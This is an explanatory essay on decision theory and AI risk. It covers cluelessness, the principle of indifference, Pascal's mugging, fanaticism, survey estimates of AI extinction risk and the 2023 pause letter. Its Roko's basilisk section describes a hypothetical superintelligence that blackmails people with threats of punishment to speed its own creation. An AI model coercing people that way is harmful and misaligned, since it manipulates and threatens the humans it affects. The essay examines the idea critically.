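# When speculative considerations cancel out in decisions about AI risk

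## What it means for considerations to cancel out

Arguments about how to reduce the risks of advanced AI often depend on long, doubtful chains of cause and effect. The same research might help prevent a catastrophe or might speed up the development of systems that cause one. When such speculative effects point in opposite directions, people often reply that they cancel out and that only the more immediate and obvious effects need to be counted. This reply has an exact meaning in decision theory but several looser ones in conversation, and people easily shift between them.

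Suppose a funder receives an application to build a public benchmark, a standard set of tests of how well AI models perform dangerous tasks. One adviser argues that the benchmark might give governments an early warning, and that a government acting on it might avert a disaster. Another argues that AI companies might train on the benchmark and reach the dangerous abilities sooner. Both scenarios are unlikely. The funder says that they cancel out, and judges the application on its competent team, its modest budget and the dataset's usefulness to other researchers. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, lists a similar worry about benchmarks among several cases where work meant to make AI safer might make it more dangerous. Another is AI control, the effort to keep possibly untrustworthy models in check, which could speed up the race between companies more than it helps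 safety research.

The funder's claim can be written in terms of expected value, which is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Comparing two options requires only the expected difference between them. Let *p* be the chance that funding the benchmark averts a disaster that would otherwise happen, *q* the chance that funding it causes a disaster that would otherwise not happen, and *V* the value at stake in either case. Together, the two long shots add (*p* − *q*) × *V* to the case for funding. They cancel in expectation when this product is exactly zero, which, with equal stakes, means that *p* equals *q*.

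The considerations don't cancel out if *p* and *q* are only roughly equal. If the stakes are eight billion lives and *p* exceeds *q* by one in a billion, the difference is worth eight lives in expectation, which may well outweigh everything else in the application. So the funder has made a strong claim about two numbers that nobody has measured.

The funder could have claimed only that nobody knows whether the grant would do good or harm overall, which is weaker and much easier to defend. This is sign uncertainty, and it is compatible with any expected value. A gambler offered even odds on heads, with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, does not know whether the bet will win but should still take it.

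### Actual effects and expected effects

"It all cancels out" can be a prediction that the good and bad side effects of an act will add up to about nothing. It can also be the claim that a person deciding today has no more reason to expect good side effects than bad ones, even though the side effects may turn out to be enormous. The prediction is almost always false, but the claim about expectations is sometimes true, and the philosopher Hilary Greaves has given the standard defence of it.

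Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), starts with someone who helps an old lady across the road. Helping her slightly changes both people's movements for the rest of the day, which delays or advances other people's journeys and alters who meets whom. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds is very likely to change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is then born, who does different things for a lifetime and has different descendants. Because the number of altered lives grows with each generation, the example makes it hard to believe an older view in ethics, which Greaves traces to G. E. Moore and J. J. C. Smart, that the distant effects of an act soon die away like ripples on a pond. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, retells a grimmer case, a priest's story that his predecessor at the cathedral in Passau had, as a boy, pulled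 the young Adolf Hitler out of the Danube.

Greaves uses the theory of random walks to argue against the view, held by some philosophers, that these large effects offset one another. Suppose an act has 10,000 independent side effects, each equally likely to save one life or end one. The average net effect is zero, but the typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of effects (for *n* effects, it is √(2*n*/π)). With 10,000 effects, the typical distance is about 80 lives in either direction, and the chance of landing exactly on zero is under 1%. With a million effects, the typical distance is about 800 lives.

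The relevant comparison is between the net side effect, 80 or 800, and the benefit of helping one old lady once. The intuition that everything cancels out probably comes from comparing the net with the total instead, since 80 is less than 1% of 10,000 and 800 is an even smaller fraction of a million. Real side effects are also not independent, because one person's actions tend to be related, and positive correlation makes the net larger. Greaves therefore concedes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping the old lady will turn out better than walking on.

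Expected value is different, because possible side effects can cancel out. Suppose there is a probability *r* that helping leads to the birth of a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, who does harm *D* and would otherwise never have been born. In the mirror image of this story, which has probability *s*, walking on leads to the dictator and helping does not. Together the two stories change the expected value of helping, compared with walking on, by (*s* − *r*) × *D*. Greaves argues that the pedestrian has no reason to think one story more likely than the other, so *r* and *s* should be exactly equal, and the product is zero however large *D* is. The same applies to every other side effect that has a mirror image, which leaves only the benefit of getting the old lady safely across the road.

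Greaves calls this kind of ignorance simple cluelessness. The pedestrian knows nothing useful about the distant effects of either option, but every story about the effects of one has an equally plausible counterpart for the other.

### The principle of indifference

The argument depends on the step from "no reason to favour either story" to "equal probability". James Lenman, whose 2000 paper started the modern debate, had already attacked that step. He was arguing against consequentialism, the family of moral theories on which the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. He argued that such theories give no guidance if nearly all of an act's consequences cannot be foreseen. In his view, appealing to expected value does not solve this problem, because it relies on a principle that leads to contradictions.

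Two propositions are evidentially symmetric for someone who has no more reason to believe one than the other. Under the principle of indifference, that person should give them equal probability. The principle looks obviously right for a coin known only to have two sides. But it can give contradictory answers when there is more than one way to divide up the possibilities, which philosophers call the problem of multiple partitions. For example, someone is about to take a book from a shelf where each cover is a single colour, and a person with no evidence about the colours has to guess how likely a red one is. The principle seems to apply however the guesser divides up the colours. If the possibilities are red and not red, the probability of red is one half. If they are red, green, blue, yellow and anything else, it is one fifth.

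The difficulty also arises for quantities that scientists measure, where neither description is odd, so it can't be blamed only on the odd list of colours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) mentions the time that ice stays in a cloud and the rate at which it falls, which are inversely related and describe essentially the same thing. Suppose a forecaster knows only that the ice stays up for between one and two hours. The chance that it falls out within ninety minutes is one half if the forecaster spreads belief evenly over the time, but two thirds if the forecaster spreads it evenly over the fall rate.

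Greaves accepts all of this but doesn't think it settles the matter. The paradoxes refute a fully general principle of indifference, but almost any true principle is a special case of some broader false one. Everyone also relies on indifference reasoning in practice. Medical statisticians commonly start from a "flat" prior, which favours no hypothesis before the data come in, and a patient who rejected every such assumption would have no grounds for trusting a doctor's estimate that a test result means disease. Greaves therefore argues that some restricted version of the principle must be true, even though nobody yet knows how to state it, and that it plainly covers the pedestrian's case.

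That argument relies heavily on the word "plainly". Still, the pedestrian's case has a symmetry that the bookshelf lacks. Swapping "help" and "walk on" turns each dictator story into its twin, so the symmetry itself determines how to divide the cases, and there is no rival division like the bookshelf's other list of colours. This also suggests a way to test other cases, which is to swap the options in the story and check whether it is still as believable.

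Two other defences make weaker claims. Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, accepts that nobody can defend the principle independently, but argues that practical reasoning cannot do without it, so the difficulty is not a special problem for consequentialists. Chappell, in the forum post *consequentialism and cluelessness*, avoids committing to any particular indifference principle. He argues that saving a life has an expected value of one life saved, and that baseless speculation about the distant future gives no compelling reason to revise that estimate. He claims only that one may leave the estimate alone, and contrasts this with Greaves's stronger position that rationality plausibly requires doing so.

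Lenman also objected that a saved life is so small beside the unseen consequences that it is hardly a reason to act. The usual answer is that the strength of a reason depends on the size of the benefit itself, and a life is worth the same whatever else may be going on. He also found it strange to treat not knowing whether an act will be wonderful or catastrophic like knowing that it makes no difference. The two states do differ, and the first should make people anxious and eager for information, but it does not follow that they call for different choices when no information is available.

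### When the reasons differ in kind

So far the defence covers only far effects about which one knows nothing in particular. The funder has something more specific: a mechanism by which the benchmark might help and another by which it might hurt. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness, and it has three conditions:

1. There are some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of the first option would systematically tend to be substantially better than those of the second.
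2. There are also some reasons to think the reverse.
3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against one another.

Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that gives out insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators rank it highly based on a fairly solid estimate of how many young children's deaths the nets prevent. In her lecture slides, Greaves puts the cost at about $3,000 per life saved, or roughly $50 per year of healthy life.

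But saving children also affects the size of the population. It makes the population larger at first, and the children may later have children of their own, but parents may also have fewer children when fewer die, so even the direction of the long-run effect is debatable. If the population does grow, there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. Foreign money for clinics and nets may also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care themselves. Greaves judges that the knock-on effects of saving one life are almost certainly larger in size than the benefit of the sixty or so years that the child gains, but nobody knows whether those effects are good or bad overall.

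The principle of indifference does not justify giving two sides equal weight here just because there are reasons for each. The arguments themselves are not symmetrical. The case for overpopulation rests on things like pressure on resources, and the case for underpopulation is not the same argument in reverse. Someone who has heard both has no more reason to settle on a credence of 50% than on 40% or 63%. Greaves says that no remotely plausible principle tells people to assign equal credence to a claim and its denial whenever the arguments for and against are inconclusive.

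The swapping test gives the same result. "Moving my hand to the left might set off a hurricane" becomes "keeping my hand still might set off a hurricane", which is just as believable. "Giving out bednets might increase the population by keeping children alive" becomes "withholding bednets might increase the population by keeping children alive", which is absurd. The funder's stories also fail the test. Declining to fund a benchmark does not give governments the warning the benchmark would have given. The two advisers describe different mechanisms with different probabilities, and having one adviser on each side is no evidence that the probabilities match.

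It matters why the evidence fails to settle the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes evidence that is balanced because there is too little of it from evidence that is balanced because it conflicts. There is too little evidence about a coin that nobody has ever tossed. The evidence conflicts when two equally reliable witnesses disagree about a coin, one saying it is biased towards heads and the other towards tails. In the witness case one might still argue for 50%, because the witnesses are equally reliable and their reports are opposites. That argument no longer works if the witnesses are not equally reliable or are describing different features of the coin. Most disputes about the distant effects of a policy resemble this last case.

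### Whether the line is sharp

Some critics deny that simple and complex cluelessness are separate kinds of thing. Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that the distinction fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes. Greaves's own example of helping an old lady across the road is open to this objection. People who see the help may come to think of kindness as more normal and copy it, and there is no equally believable story in which the sight teaches them cruelty. That is a reason to expect helping to have good distant effects. But more kindness may also mean more donations to health charities, hence perhaps more people, and hence perhaps faster technological change and a greater danger of human extinction. Both chains are far-fetched, but neither has an opposite that would cancel it out, and it is not clear how to weigh them against each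 other. Taken literally, the three conditions make helping the old lady a case of complex cluelessness.

The same thing happens with a choice between two chairs. One is nearer, so it takes less effort to reach. One is within earshot of a conversation, and one looks slightly older and is more likely to leave a splinter. If a defender of the distinction stipulates that the chairs look identical and stand on either side of an aisle, the critic will find some other difference. On this view, choices differ only in how much evidence there is, and a sensible person doesn't investigate the chairs because doing so would probably take more effort than it is worth, not because the considerations are perfectly symmetrical.

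The critics seem to be right that perfectly symmetrical choices are rare, perhaps nonexistent, but this weakens the argument for cancelling less than one might expect. Greaves counts an effect as foreseeable if a person has clear overall reason to think it likelier on one option than on the other, even when it is extremely unlikely on both. The copying of kind acts, if it is real, is therefore foreseeable and counts slightly in favour of helping. The possibility that either choice leads to a future dictator remains unforeseeable, so those effects still cancel out.

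The argument does not justify dismissing the chain of effects through charities and population, which has no mirror image and no clear overall direction. Any real choice will have some effects like this. Nearly everybody would call them negligible in the case of the chairs, but they may be most of what matters for the benchmark. Calling them negligible is a judgment about probabilities and stakes, and it does not follow from symmetry.

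### Beliefs without a single number

Orthodox Bayesians hold that a rational person has a definite probability for everything, so they would say that if the funder's answer should not be 50%, it should be some other number. Perhaps each person simply has to settle on a credence, by whatever means, and then choose the option with the highest expected value. Greaves calls this the sceptical response and allows that it may be correct.

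The alternative is to use imprecise credences, which represent a person's beliefs by a set of probability assignments instead of a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee whose members each have a definite opinion. The usual motivating example involves two coins. Somebody has watched the first coin land a hundred times, about half of them heads. The second coin has an unknown bias, and nobody has seen it tossed. A precise Bayesian may well give heads a probability of 0.5 for both coins, while someone with imprecise credences can give 0.5 for the first and the whole range from 0 to 1 for the second. Defenders of precision reply that the difference already appears in how beliefs respond to evidence, since one more toss should barely change an opinion about the first coin but should change an opinion about the second a lot. That is true, but it gives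 the person no reason to prefer a bet on the first coin, as many people do.

A small example shows how imprecision affects a decision. The forum post *a note against the maximality rule* uses a range of 0.45 to 0.65 for the probability that a pause in AI development would lower the risk of extinction. Suppose the funder has the same range for the probability that the benchmark makes the world safer, and that the only possible outcomes are a success worth 100 units and a backfire worth −100. The last column shows what happens when the grant also brings a guaranteed benefit of one unit, such as a useful dataset.

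| Probability that the benchmark helps | Expected value of funding, compared with declining | With a certain benefit of 1 added |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | −10 | −9 |
| 0.50 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.65 | +30 | +31 |

A funder with a precise credence of 0.5 is exactly balanced in the middle column, so the considerations cancel in the proper sense and adding the dataset is enough to decide the choice. For a funder with the whole range of credences, the dataset adds a unit to every row but doesn't decide the choice, because the top row is still negative and the bottom row still positive. Philosophers call the added unit a mild sweetening, and use it to test whether someone regards two options as equally good or cannot compare them.

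Maximality is the rule that recurs in this debate for choosing with imprecise credences. As Mogensen defines it, an option is permissible unless some other option has higher expected value on every probability assignment in the set. Here both funding and declining are permissible, but the funder does not regard them as equally good. If the range were 0.55 to 0.65, funding would have higher expected value on every assignment, and declining would be impermissible. Mogensen uses the rule to argue that someone who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer the bednets to a charity that grants wishes to sick children.

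With more than two options the rule can be surprisingly permissive. Add a quarter-sized grant, which brings a quarter of the benefits and harms and costs 2.5 units in extra paperwork. Its expected value runs from −5 to +5. No probability in the range makes it the best choice: declining beats it up to 0.55, and full funding beats it from there on. But neither rival beats it on every assignment, since it loses less than full funding at the bottom of the range and gains more than declining at the top. So under maximality the funder may choose it. Under a stricter rule, which Mogensen calls the liberal rule, an option must be best on at least one assignment, and the quarter-sized grant fails. (The names are a trap for readers, because Greaves's "liberal criterion" is Mogensen's maximality.)

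Greaves doubts how much of this captures what troubles people. If maximality implies only that both options are permitted, the donor to a malaria charity is in much the same position as someone choosing between two equally good bales of hay, a choice that would trouble nobody. She tentatively prefers an account on which it is indeterminate whether each option is permitted. She also points out that the three conditions hold for decisions about going to war, taking a job, having children or giving up caffeine, which people mostly make without feeling paralysed. She suggests that either donors worry too much or the three conditions do not identify the source of their worry.

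### Four different moves

In ordinary speech, "those considerations cancel" can express any of four positions. They are easy to confuse because all four can lead the funder to look only at the team, the budget and the dataset. But they rest on different grounds and have different implications when the evidence changes. The last column covers the case where the early-warning story becomes very slightly more probable and nothing else changes.

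| Move | What the funder asserts | What would justify it | After the small change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling | The long shots add exactly zero to the expected difference | Matching probabilities and stakes, as with mirror-image stories | The long shots now favour funding |
| Discounting as improbable | The chances are too small to deserve any weight | A defensible threshold, and chances that fall below it | Nothing, unless the chance crosses the threshold |
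| Setting aside | The choice will rest on other effects, whatever these sum to | A reason why effects one cannot weigh should not govern the choice | Nothing, while the effect remains one that the funder cannot weigh |
| Suspending judgment | No view on which option is better overall | Evidence too thin or too conflicted to support a comparison | Usually nothing |

Discounting an effect as too unlikely does not require an opposing argument. A funder who had heard only the story about early warning could dismiss it as too unlikely to matter, but could not say that it cancelled, because there would be nothing to cancel it. Effects can also cancel when they are likely, as with helping the old lady, which will almost certainly change who exists in a hundred years. Greaves's definition of a foreseeable effect separates cancelling from improbability, since a very unlikely effect still counts if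 the choice shifts its probability in a definite direction. Anyone who wants to ignore such an effect has to defend a probability threshold, and with eight billion lives at stake, even a one-in-a-million chance amounts to 8,000 lives in expectation.

Setting speculative effects aside is the hardest to tell from cancelling, because in both cases the decision rests on the plain effects. Someone who says that the speculative effects cancel has to explain how they know that the two sides match, whereas someone who sets them aside makes no such claim but has to explain why it is reasonable to ignore effects that may be far larger than the ones they are counting. Chappell defends setting aside by refusing to revise an estimate because of baseless speculation. This defence is strongest when the speculation really is baseless, but the funder's advisers have given reasons for theirs.

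Suspending judgment also differs from believing that the odds are even. DiGiovanni asks whether one outcome is more likely than another, less likely, or exactly as likely. Someone who suspends judgment answers "none of the above". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rough measure of how far the evidence leaves a question open, which is one minus the sum of the lowest probability a person assigns to a claim and the lowest they assign to its denial. For the funder's range, that is 1 − (0.45 + 0.35), or 0.2. It is zero for anyone with a precise credence, including a credence of exactly 0.5.

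Suspending judgment about the total effects does not by itself tell the funder what to do. DiGiovanni suggests choosing on some other ground, such as a moral rule that does not depend on total consequences. The funder may still end up choosing by the dataset. But a funder who can't tell which of these long shots is bigger, and concludes that together they add up to zero, has moved from suspending judgment to cancelling without giving an argument.

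## Threats and promises from imagined superintelligences

The reply that speculative considerations cancel is most convincing when the speculation concerns a powerful being that somebody has made up. The oldest example is Pascal's wager, in which the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that a prudent person should try to believe in God, because a believer gains eternal happiness if God exists and loses only a few worldly pleasures if not. Infinite happiness multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the argument applies even to someone who thinks God is extremely unlikely to exist.

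The usual answer to Pascal's wager is the many-gods objection. Other religions promise rewards too, and it is easy to imagine a god who admits only atheists to heaven. Yudkowsky (2007) noted in *Pascal's Mugging* that this objection is easy to make because every reward is infinite, so nobody has to ask whether one side is slightly bigger. Strictly, though, infinity minus infinity is undefined, so the rival rewards don't cancel to zero. Expected value simply can't settle the choice, which is enough to block Pascal's argument.

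### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described a version of Pascal's wager with finite stakes. A stranger claims that our world is a computer simulation and threatens to use magic powers from outside it to create and kill 3^^^^3 people unless you hand over five dollars. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still.

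Even if the story is absurdly improbable, its stakes can be large enough to outweigh that. On one standard way of assigning probabilities, a hypothesis loses half its probability for each extra bit needed to describe it. But a very short description can name a very large number, so the stakes grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky worried about an AI that followed this arithmetic literally. Unless the far-fetched scenarios exactly balanced, tiny differences between them would determine everything it did.

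Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the story into a dialogue with smaller numbers. Pascal's wallet holds ten livres, worth one happy day to him. He thinks there is a one in ten quadrillion chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise he makes. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. The expected gain is 100 happy days, against the one he would give up, so Pascal, who maximises expected value, hands over the wallet.

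In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) argue that Pascal can answer the mugger by imagining many muggers, much as the many-gods objection answers Pascal's wager. They extend the dialogue by adding a stranger, who asks how likely it is that somebody else in the alley will give Pascal the same 1,000 quadrillion days because he refused the mugger. On their account, the mugger's trick is to draw attention to one remote possibility and not to its counterparts. Pascal may discount the possibility the mugger points out if he notices an overlooked one that is equally likely, has equally large stakes, and favors refusing.

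This is the same argument from mirror-image stories. Like Greaves, Hiller and Hasan do not apply it to every improbable effect. For example, a single car journey has a small chance of making climate change worse and an even smaller chance of making it better, so its expected harm still counts.

### How exact the match must be

Suppose two opposed scenarios each have a probability of about one in a trillion, with 10^30 lives at stake in each. Each scenario alone represents 10^18 expected lives. If one is 1% more probable than the other, 10^16 expected lives remain after the two are offset, more than a million times the number of people now alive. The table keeps the probability at one in a trillion and varies the stakes.

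| Lives at stake | Expected lives on each side | Left over from a 1% imbalance | Imbalance that leaves one expected life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.008 | 0.00008 | 12,500% |
| 10^16 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.01% |
| 10^30 | 10^18 | 10^16 | One part in 10^18 |

With eight billion lives at stake, the two probabilities don't need to match, because each side amounts to less than a hundredth of a life in expectation. With 10^30 lives at stake, they have to agree to about eighteen significant figures. If the stakes have no upper limit, no finite number of figures is enough.

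Nobody can estimate probabilities precisely enough to show that two long shots cancel exactly, so judging them "about equally likely" is useless here. An exact zero has to come from a symmetry, as it does for Greaves's pedestrian. But any evidence, however weak, that bears differently on the two long shots breaks the symmetry, and enormous stakes then magnify the difference. Yudkowsky makes this argument in a later post, *Pascal's Muggle* (2013). He calls it silly to suppose that the chance of the mugger saving people is offset by the chance of him killing them. He sees no mathematical reason why the two should balance, and even if they did at first, the mugger's saying "save" would upset the balance.

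### Whether the mugger's word counts

Bostrom's mugger argues that his word surely counts a little, even if it isn't conclusive. Commenters under *Pascal's Mugging* disagreed about this. One said that paying might just as well cause the deaths as prevent them, and that typing "QWERTYUIOP" might also doom countless people if the simulation's owners were strange enough, yet nobody worries about typing it. Another replied that the mugger has said what he will do, and people keep their word more often than chance would predict. A third doubted that this holds for someone with such an obvious motive to lie.

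Hiller and Hasan develop the third commenter's doubt using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. Someone with the power to grant quadrillions of happy days would have little need for a wallet, and so would be much less likely to attempt a mugging than someone without it. The demand should therefore make Pascal less confident that the mugger has such power.

That seems right, but it doesn't restore the balance. Suppose Pascal starts with a credence of one in a quadrillion that the stranger has magic powers, and the demand for his wallet lowers it to one in 100 quadrillion. Suppose also that 60% of magical muggers would reward only those who pay, and 40% would reward only those who refuse. Paying rather than refusing then raises Pascal's chance of a reward by 20% of one in 100 quadrillion, or one in 500 quadrillion. If the promised reward is 1,000 quadrillion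 happy days, the expected gain is two days, which is twice what the wallet is worth, and the mugger can always increase it by promising more.

Hiller and Hasan answer more broadly that the comparison should include every other extraordinary thing that might happen if Pascal keeps his wallet. They argue that, taking all of these together, he has no reason to assign more expected value to one side than to the other. They concede that if he did have a reason, perhaps he should accept the offer. But the promise itself looks like a weak reason. The other possibilities may well balance out, and the promise would then add weight to handing over the wallet. Pascal could still suspend judgment about which total is greater, but he would then need some other reason to keep the wallet.

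### Roko's basilisk

A threat that nobody has made avoids the problem of testimony. In 2010 a user called Roko described one on LessWrong, the online forum that Yudkowsky founded. Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it could exist and had not done all they could to bring it about. Expecting punishment would give those people a reason to help now, which would benefit the AI. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it for several years, and the idea became famous as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical reptile whose glance kills.

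The standard reply is that an AI that punishes the opposite conduct is just as easy to imagine, but such an AI is not obviously as probable. Roko's AI has a motive, since fear of it speeds up its own creation, whereas an AI known to punish its helpers would delay its own. A rival AI that punishes everyone who failed to help it doesn't cancel the threat either, because a person who helps neither AI has both to fear. A better counterpart is an AI that dislikes people who give in to blackmail, because giving in makes blackmail more profitable. That AI also has a motive, but it may not be exactly as likely as Roko's, and if the stakes are large enough, even a small difference in probability would keep the two threats from cancelling out.

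So the basilisk requires a different objection, which is that its threat makes little sense. Once the AI exists, punishing people cannot change what they did earlier, and it uses up resources. The threat can only work on people who would respond to it, so the AI has no reason to threaten someone who firmly ignores such threats. This objection makes the basilisk much less likely and doesn't depend on another possibility balancing it. Someone who believes the stakes are unlimited can still ask whether the basilisk is unlikely enough to ignore.

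### Other ways to refuse, and what they cost

If opposing possibilities do not reliably cancel out, Pascal needs another reason to keep his wallet. Most proposals change the probabilities, the values or the rule for combining them.

**The leverage penalty**, which the economist Robin Hanson suggested and *Pascal's Muggle* develops, lowers the probability assigned to large promises. If a world contains *N* people, only a handful can decide the fate of all *N*, so the prior probability of being one of them is roughly 1 in *N*. That probability falls as fast as the mugger's promises grow, so promising to save a thousand times more people no longer makes the offer more attractive.

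The drawback appears when the evidence is good. Yudkowsky imagines that the mugger tears open the sky and displays himself at a keyboard, ready to save a googolplex of people (10 to the power of a googol, which is 10^100). Someone who began with odds of one in a googolplex would still have to disbelieve him, because no human brain can take in enough evidence to overcome such odds. The same person would have to reject a well-confirmed theory of physics if it implied that humanity could have a googolplex of descendants.

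In a milder version, one acts on the expected value while disbelieving the story. If the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely on the mugger's account than otherwise, the five dollars saves about a billion lives in expectation, so one pays while remaining almost certain that he is lying. Yudkowsky found this "a bit suspicious" but could think of nothing better, and he still considered the problem wide open. The penalty must also be combined with a separate penalty on complexity. Otherwise, each value of *N* adds a 1 in *N* chance of saving *N* people, which is one expected life, and the sum over all *N* is infinite.

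**Bounded utility** changes the values by putting a ceiling on how good or bad an outcome can be. Suppose the ceiling is 1 and saving a trillion lives already scores 0.99. No promised outcome can score more than 1, so a small enough chance of getting it is worth almost nothing. But on the same scale, saving a trillion lives for certain is better than a 98% chance of saving any larger number, even one with a googol digits. The ceiling also makes a choice today depend on how close the world already is to it, and so possibly on how well people lived in ancient Egypt.

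**Ignoring tiny probabilities** changes the decision rule. The naturalist Buffon proposed this in the eighteenth century, and the philosopher Bradley Monton has recently defended it. Monton argues that people live only once, and a policy of taking very unlikely gambles will almost certainly never succeed within one lifetime. But any sizeable probability can be divided into tiny ones. Hiller and Hasan's mugger might knock Pascal out in ten seconds, or in ten seconds and a quadrillionth, and so on. If Pascal ignored each exact moment because its probability is negligible, he would foolishly fail to step back.

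These proposals all try to avoid fanaticism, which *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines as the view that for any sure benefit and any probability above zero, however small, some prize is large enough to make a gamble with that probability the better choice. Wilkinson also finds this view counterintuitive, but argues that denying it is worse.

In his simplest argument, a 99.9999% chance of saving ten billion lives seems better than saving one life for certain. A very slightly smaller chance of saving vastly more seems better still. Each step multiplies the probability by 0.999999, so after about 28 million steps the chance of saving anyone is below one in a trillion. If every step is an improvement, and "better than" is transitive, the last gamble is better than saving one life for certain. To reject this conclusion, one has to say that at some point a tiny loss of probability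 outweighs any increase in the number of lives saved.

Wilkinson admits that many people will accept such a cutoff and consider it a minor drawback, so he gives further arguments. One is the Egyptian problem, which affects more views than bounded utility. Another is that opponents of fanaticism must sometimes rank two options one way while knowing that they would rank them differently if they learned more. He also distrusts the intuition against fanaticism, citing experiments in which many people treated an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm as no worse than a safe one, and some would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

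Critics have answered some of the arguments for fanaticism. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, argues that several of them count against only the less plausible moderate views, and that the rest cause difficulties for fanatics as well. Jeffrey Russell and Zachary Goodsell have objected to the Egyptian argument, which Wilkinson defends in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. Moderates have a decent case that refusing the mugger is reasonable, but they have not shown that refusing has no drawbacks.

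Accepting fanaticism would not by itself oblige anyone to pay. Wilkinson's argument compares a long shot with a sure thing, but Pascal faces long shots on both sides, and five dollars may buy a better long shot elsewhere. Still, a fanatic who wants to keep the money because the possibilities cancel needs them to cancel exactly, while a moderate, who has some other reason to ignore the remainder, can rely on a rough match.

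### Whether AI risk is a Pascalian long shot

People sometimes dismiss all concern about AI risk as a Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky, who coined the phrase and now regrets it, complains that people apply it to any argument with very high stakes. In his view, Pascal's wager fails because the probability is low, and high stakes don't make a probability low. So whether the comparison fits AI risk depends on how probable the risk is.

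Estimates of the risk from AI vary enormously, but hardly any are small enough to be Pascalian. The best-known large survey to ask AI researchers for a number dates from 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 respondents to one version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates ranging from less than 0.01%, by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

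More recent evidence also supports this, though much of it is individual opinion. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also gave at least 10% and called the figure "ridiculously high". Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development, though this is a view about policy and not a probability estimate.

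*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the 2023 survey's question. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models learned from much the same human writing, so their agreement is weak evidence about the risk.

These figures are all estimates, and researchers who make news by warning about extinction are not a random sample. But the gap is so wide that this hardly matters. Even if the survey's median were a thousand times too high, the risk would be 0.005%, which is fifty million times one in a trillion. Someone who thinks the true figure is Pascalian has to argue that almost the whole field is wrong by many orders of magnitude, and the size of the stakes is not evidence for that.

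The stakes don't have to be astronomical, either. A programme of research and regulation that reduced the risk of extinction from 5% to 4.5% would save 40 million lives in expectation, counting only the eight billion people now alive.

A better version of the objection concerns what one person can do. If 10,000 people contribute equally to that programme, each has about a one in two million chance of making the difference. Anyone who ignores chances below one in a million would tell all 10,000 not to contribute, and so lose the whole half a percentage point. In expectation, each contributor saves 4,000 lives. People take chances of about that size seriously when they wear a seat belt for a short drive.

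The objection fails even with the leverage penalty. Yudkowsky's rough figures give a prior probability of about 10^-68 for being one of the few humans on whom a future spanning the reachable galaxies depends. Overcoming that takes 226 bits of evidence, and looking around a room on Earth provides far more. Almost all of the improbability comes from being an early human at all, and being one of the 10,000 who work on a particular risk adds little.

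A Pascalian argument can still arise when an act has a small enough chance of affecting the outcome. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), a mugger in a pub asks for a pint of beer, relying only on the size of the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday act affects it. Hiller and Hasan reply that at least some of these chances have symmetrical counterparts. This is plausible for the pint, since buying it and not buying it seem equally likely to start a chain of events that ends in extinction. The benchmark grant is different because there are specific reasons on each side, and a 5% chance of catastrophe does not show which side deserves more weight.

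## Whether to pause AI development

Deciding whether to pause AI development raises the funder's problem on a far larger scale. Supporters and opponents both describe specific ways a pause could change the risk of catastrophe, and few are improbable enough to dismiss as Pascalian. Anyone who wants to leave these effects out of the decision has to show that they cancel out, or give another reason to ignore them.

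### From a six-month pause to "pacing the frontier"

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Stein-Perlman's *FLI open letter* (2023) reproduces the text, in which the signatories complained that nobody was planning for advanced AI with the care it needed. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the organisers were not asking for a halt to all AI research or to the use of systems already on the market.

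More than 30,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause, but no leading laboratory stopped. When the six months ran out, the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) cited steps governments had taken in the meantime, including a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in the US Congress and emergency meetings at the White House.

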